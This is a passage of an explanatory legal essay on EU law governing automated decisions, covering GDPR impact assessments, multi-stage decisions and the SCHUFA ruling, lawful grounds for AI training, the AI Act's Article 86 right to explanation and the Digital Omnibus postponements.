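In 2017, Edwards and Veale doubted that a right exercised by one person at a time could do much about systems that sort people into groups. Kaminski and Malgieri raised a similar worry in IDPL in 2021. They thought the debate over a right to explanation had become too narrow, and turned to another part of the GDPR, the impact assessment.

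### Explanations from impact assessments

Article 35 requires a controller to carry out an assessment before using personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The controller must describe the planned use, show that it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out measures to address them. The article specifically covers extensive profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It omits the word "solely", so a bank whose loan officers review every score would still need an assessment.

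Kaminski and Malgieri saw two approaches to algorithms in the GDPR, individual rights and what they called systemic governance. The second brings expertise and oversight to the system as a whole, largely by having public authorities and companies share the work. Legal scholars had written a great deal about individual rights but little about how the two approaches interact. Kaminski and Malgieri proposed linking them through the impact assessment, a tool of systemic governance that they argued should also count among the "suitable" safeguards Article 22 requires for individuals.

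They wanted controllers to use the assessment to produce "multi-layered explanations". With the invented scorecard, for example, the bank could explain how it chose its three factors and checked them for errors, how refusal rates differ between men and women, and why this applicant scored 45. The refusal rates for men and women would help answer Edwards and Veale's objection.

The weak point is that the bank assesses itself. Article 35 does not oblige it to publish the result or send it to applicants, and the Court's 2025 ruling on Article 15 requires only an explanation of how the bank used the woman's own data. Kaminski and Malgieri acknowledged shortcomings in impact assessments and called for a model version designed for algorithms. They presented multi-layered explanations both as a description of what the GDPR is trying to do and as a better way to do it. Unless a court accepts that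 description, the woman depends on the bank choosing to follow their advice.

### Decisions made in several stages

The safeguards in Article 22 apply only if there is an automated decision, and it can be hard to say where in a long process the decision happens. In their IDPL article *Is That Your Final Decision?*, published later in 2021, Binns and Veale used simplified examples based on real systems to identify five complications, all of which could arise at the bank.

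Human review may be adequate overall but missing for some people. If software refuses everyone who scores below 40 and loan officers consider the rest, most applicants get a human decision but the lowest scorers do not. It is also unclear whether the decision is the credit agency's rating, the bank's pass mark or the officer's signature. Finally, every applicant could be refused but only some are, and the law does not specify whether the possibility of refusal is enough to count as a "significant" effect.

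The other two concern the early stages. Software may remove options before a human sees the case, so an officer who would have offered the woman a smaller loan never gets the chance. A lawyer who looks only at the last step may also overlook the earlier automated steps that most affected the result. Binns and Veale concluded that courts and regulators would struggle to find clear, fair and consistent interpretations in many realistic cases.

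The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt reviewed the article in April 2022 for Jotwell, a website where law professors recommend recent work. She thought the last complication was perhaps the most important. Her example was software that estimates how much a person is willing to pay. Staff then use the estimate in decisions about insurance, housing, credit or jobs. Article 22 doesn't apply because a human makes the final decision, although people tend to defer to a computer's result. She praised Binns and Veale for avoiding "fruitless speculations" about whether a right to explanation exists, and she pointed to a pending case that raised their problem directly.

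That case was SCHUFA (C-634/21), which later settled that Article 22 is a ban. A lender had refused a loan to a German woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about the score, it told her the number and described its method in general terms, but kept the weights secret and said its clients made the decisions. The German court saw a gap in the law if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score and the lender would not know it.

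The Court of Justice closed this gap on 7 December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly and relied on the German court's finding that a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

The Court agreed with Binns and Veale that an early stage can matter more than the last one, but its test also supports some of their pessimism. The Court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score. The same score could be an automated decision at a bank that almost always follows it but not at one that treats it as one factor among many, and the credit agency may not know which bank does which. A lender had actually refused OQ a loan, so the Court did not have to decide whether a possible effect is enough.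 It also did not consider a process in which humans review some people and not others. A later blog post, Research for Change's *Hidden Risks of Automated Decision-Making*, still criticises Article 22 for leaving controllers to work out how it applies to decisions with several steps.

The similarity between the article and the judgment is not evidence that the article influenced the Court. The German court had referred its question in October 2021, and the Court's judgment cites no scholarship.

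### The legal ground for training AI

AI is only one of the subjects International Data Privacy Law covers. In March and April 2025, its *Advance articles* list, which shows pieces published online ahead of an issue, had five titles, none of which mentions AI. They covered privacy law in Central Asia, smart cities in Singapore, China's data protection statute, genetic data under European human rights law, and the independence of Nigeria's regulator.

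On 30 March 2026 the journal published an article by Wenlong Li and three colleagues on what entitles a company to train an AI model on personal data, a question that comes before any automated decision. They compared 19 sets of guidelines that authorities around the world issued between 2020 and 2024, along with public enforcement actions against AI companies. PPC Land (2026), a news site for the marketing industry, summarised the article at length.

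For private developers, the choice has narrowed to two of the GDPR's lawful grounds, consent and "legitimate interest". Consent is difficult to get from millions of people whose words a company has copied from the web, and it is difficult to honour their requests if they later withdraw it. To rely on legitimate interest, the developer must have a genuine interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and people's fundamental rights must not outweigh it.

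Legitimate interest is a possible ground under all 19 guidelines, but Li and colleagues found that the guidelines differ on what it requires. Regulators come closest to agreement on letting people opt out. Brazil's authority was the most specific, making Meta cut the steps needed to object from eight clicks to three. Regulators partly agree that developers should consider what people reasonably expect, and France's regulator thinks that mass copying from websites typically falls outside those expectations.

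Regulators agree least on whether such copying is necessary. Britain's regulator first accepted that developers had no practical alternative, but later told them to justify their choice. Under most guidelines, developers should use only the data they strictly need, but authorities rarely punish them for collecting more. Li and colleagues warned that legitimate interest could become "little more than a formality".

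European regulators wrote most of the guidelines in their sample, so the agreement on legitimate interest is less global than the number of countries suggests. Guidelines also show what a regulator says it will require, which may differ from what it enforces. The enforcement cases give some evidence of what regulators do in practice, and they suggest that the authorities' demands vary a great deal. Italy's regulator, for instance, pursued both OpenAI and a media group that had supplied OpenAI with training material, while the British and Irish authorities dealt with Meta more gently.

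### The right to explanation in the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act contains an express right to an explanation. The European Parliament tried to put such a right into the GDPR in 2013 and failed. In June 2023 it proposed one for the AI Act, which survived the negotiations.

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, reproduces Article 86 in full. The article covers decisions based on the output of "high-risk" AI systems listed in an annex to the Act, including those used in hiring, education, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and migration. It excludes listed systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids. The person affected can ask the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system, for "clear and meaningful explanations".

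| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | The controller, which may be a credit agency | The deployer, such as a bank or employer |
| Which decisions | Solely automated decisions | Decisions based on a listed system's output, even if a human makes them |
| Effect on the person | Legal or similarly significant | The same, and the person must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
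| What she learns | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | The system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision |

The biggest difference is that Article 86 of the AI Act omits the word "solely". If a recruiter rejects a job applicant after reading a ranking produced by software, the applicant may have no right to an explanation under the GDPR, because a human actually made the decision. Under Article 86, she can still ask the employer what part the software played. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues had urged legislators to close the loophole around "solely" in the GDPR itself.

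Article 86 is also narrower because it applies only to AI, and the Act's definition of AI leaves out software that just follows rules written by humans. If the bank's staff had set the points on the invented scorecard themselves, the woman could not use Article 86, but she would keep her rights under the GDPR. Hildebrandt had warned in her Jotwell review that AI laws limited to data-driven systems would leave this kind of gap.

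The right also does not apply where another EU law already provides it. Górski concludes that this excludes credit scoring, because the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive entitles borrowers to a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment, including its logic, its risks and its effect on the decision. This is a little too sweeping, since Article 86 is excluded only "to the extent" that the other law covers the same right. But the clause probably makes Article 86 redundant for most solely automated decisions, now that the Court of Justice has found a right to explanation in the GDPR. Article 86 will likely be used mainly for decisions that humans and software make together.

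How much the deployer must say remains open. Górski argues that the right to explanation should be read broadly to include a legal justification for the decision, because a technical account is not enough. A lender could correctly tell an applicant that being 55 contributed 40 per cent towards her refusal without telling her whether it was allowed to count her age. The words "main elements of the decision" allow this reading but do not clearly require it.

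*The Right to Explanation* (2025), published in the Journal of AI Law and Regulation, finds Article 86 of the AI Act innovative but criticises its enforceability. The Act sets maximum fines for breaching many of its duties but not for breaching Article 86, so those penalties depend on national law.

Much of the work on Article 86 has appeared outside IDPL, some of it by the journal's contributors. Kaminski and Malgieri (2026) returned to the subject in a book chapter, *The Right to Explanation in the AI Act*. In Vienna, where CK's case began, Hospes, Müller and colleagues (2025) examined the theoretical basis of the right in *Enlightenment 4.0*, a report dated 28 February 2025, the day after the Court ruled on her case.

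### Dates and proposed changes

Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Parliament and Council postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems through an amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter will now apply to the systems on the high-risk list from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

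Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so the postponement does not appear to cover it, and the right should have applied since August 2026. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the EU postponed the rule that classifies the listed systems as high-risk. A deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk, and nobody can use the right, until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list, which already exists.

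She may also struggle to find out that she has something to ask about. Under Article 26(11), deployers must tell people when they use a listed system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* records a grace period for this duty. The postponement also covers Article 27, which will require public bodies, lenders and some insurers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. This is the closest the AI Act comes to the model assessment that Kaminski and Malgieri wanted, but the results go to a public authority rather than to the people affected.

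The European Commission and the European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Article 29 Working Party in 2018, have been preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact. IAPP (2026), a professional association for privacy specialists, reported in June that a draft could be published soon and a final version by the end of the year.

Article 22 of the GDPR may change too. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a separate set of amendments to the EU's data laws, which would replace the right "not to be subject" to automated decisions with a list of the cases in which a controller may make them. The three exceptions would stay, but a controller could treat an automated decision, such as a bank's decision on a loan, as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. Wachter and colleagues had asked legislators to clarify both points. The proposal does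 so, and on contracts it favours controllers.

The same package would amend the GDPR to state that developers can rely on legitimate interest to train AI, a ground that Li and colleagues found poorly defined. In March 2026 PPC Land reported that Estonia, France, Austria and Slovenia had formally opposed changes to the GDPR, while Germany wanted broader exemptions for AI training. The original Article 22 was still in force in the EU in September 2026, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. The United Kingdom, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has replaced the article with four new ones.

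### Who has used the articles

The 2017 article by Wachter and colleagues has by far the most visible readership. By June 2026, people had downloaded the version on SSRN, a public repository for research papers, 15,135 times and viewed its abstract 71,443 times. These figures exclude readers on the journal's own site and don't measure how many people who downloaded the article read it, agreed with it or cited it.

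Researchers who work on AI systems have used ideas from the journal as well as citing it. *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, for example, discusses Malgieri and Comandé's concept of legibility when it considers what the EU's rules on AI should require of developers. This affects how researchers describe the problem, but not necessarily what they build.

The articles are connected to lawmakers mainly through their authors. Wachter gave evidence to British MPs in 2017, before their committee made its recommendation on a right to explanation. But she could have done so without publishing in IDPL, and a committee's recommendation does not change the law.

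Well before their article appeared, Li and the same three colleagues wrote to the European Data Protection Board when it consulted the public on its guidelines about legitimate interest. Their *Submission to the European Data Protection Board's Public Consultation* does not show whether the Board changed its guidelines in response. PPC Land reports that Vadym Honcharenko, a privacy engineer at Google, shared the article on LinkedIn soon after it was published and singled out how far regulators agreed or disagreed about reducing risks.
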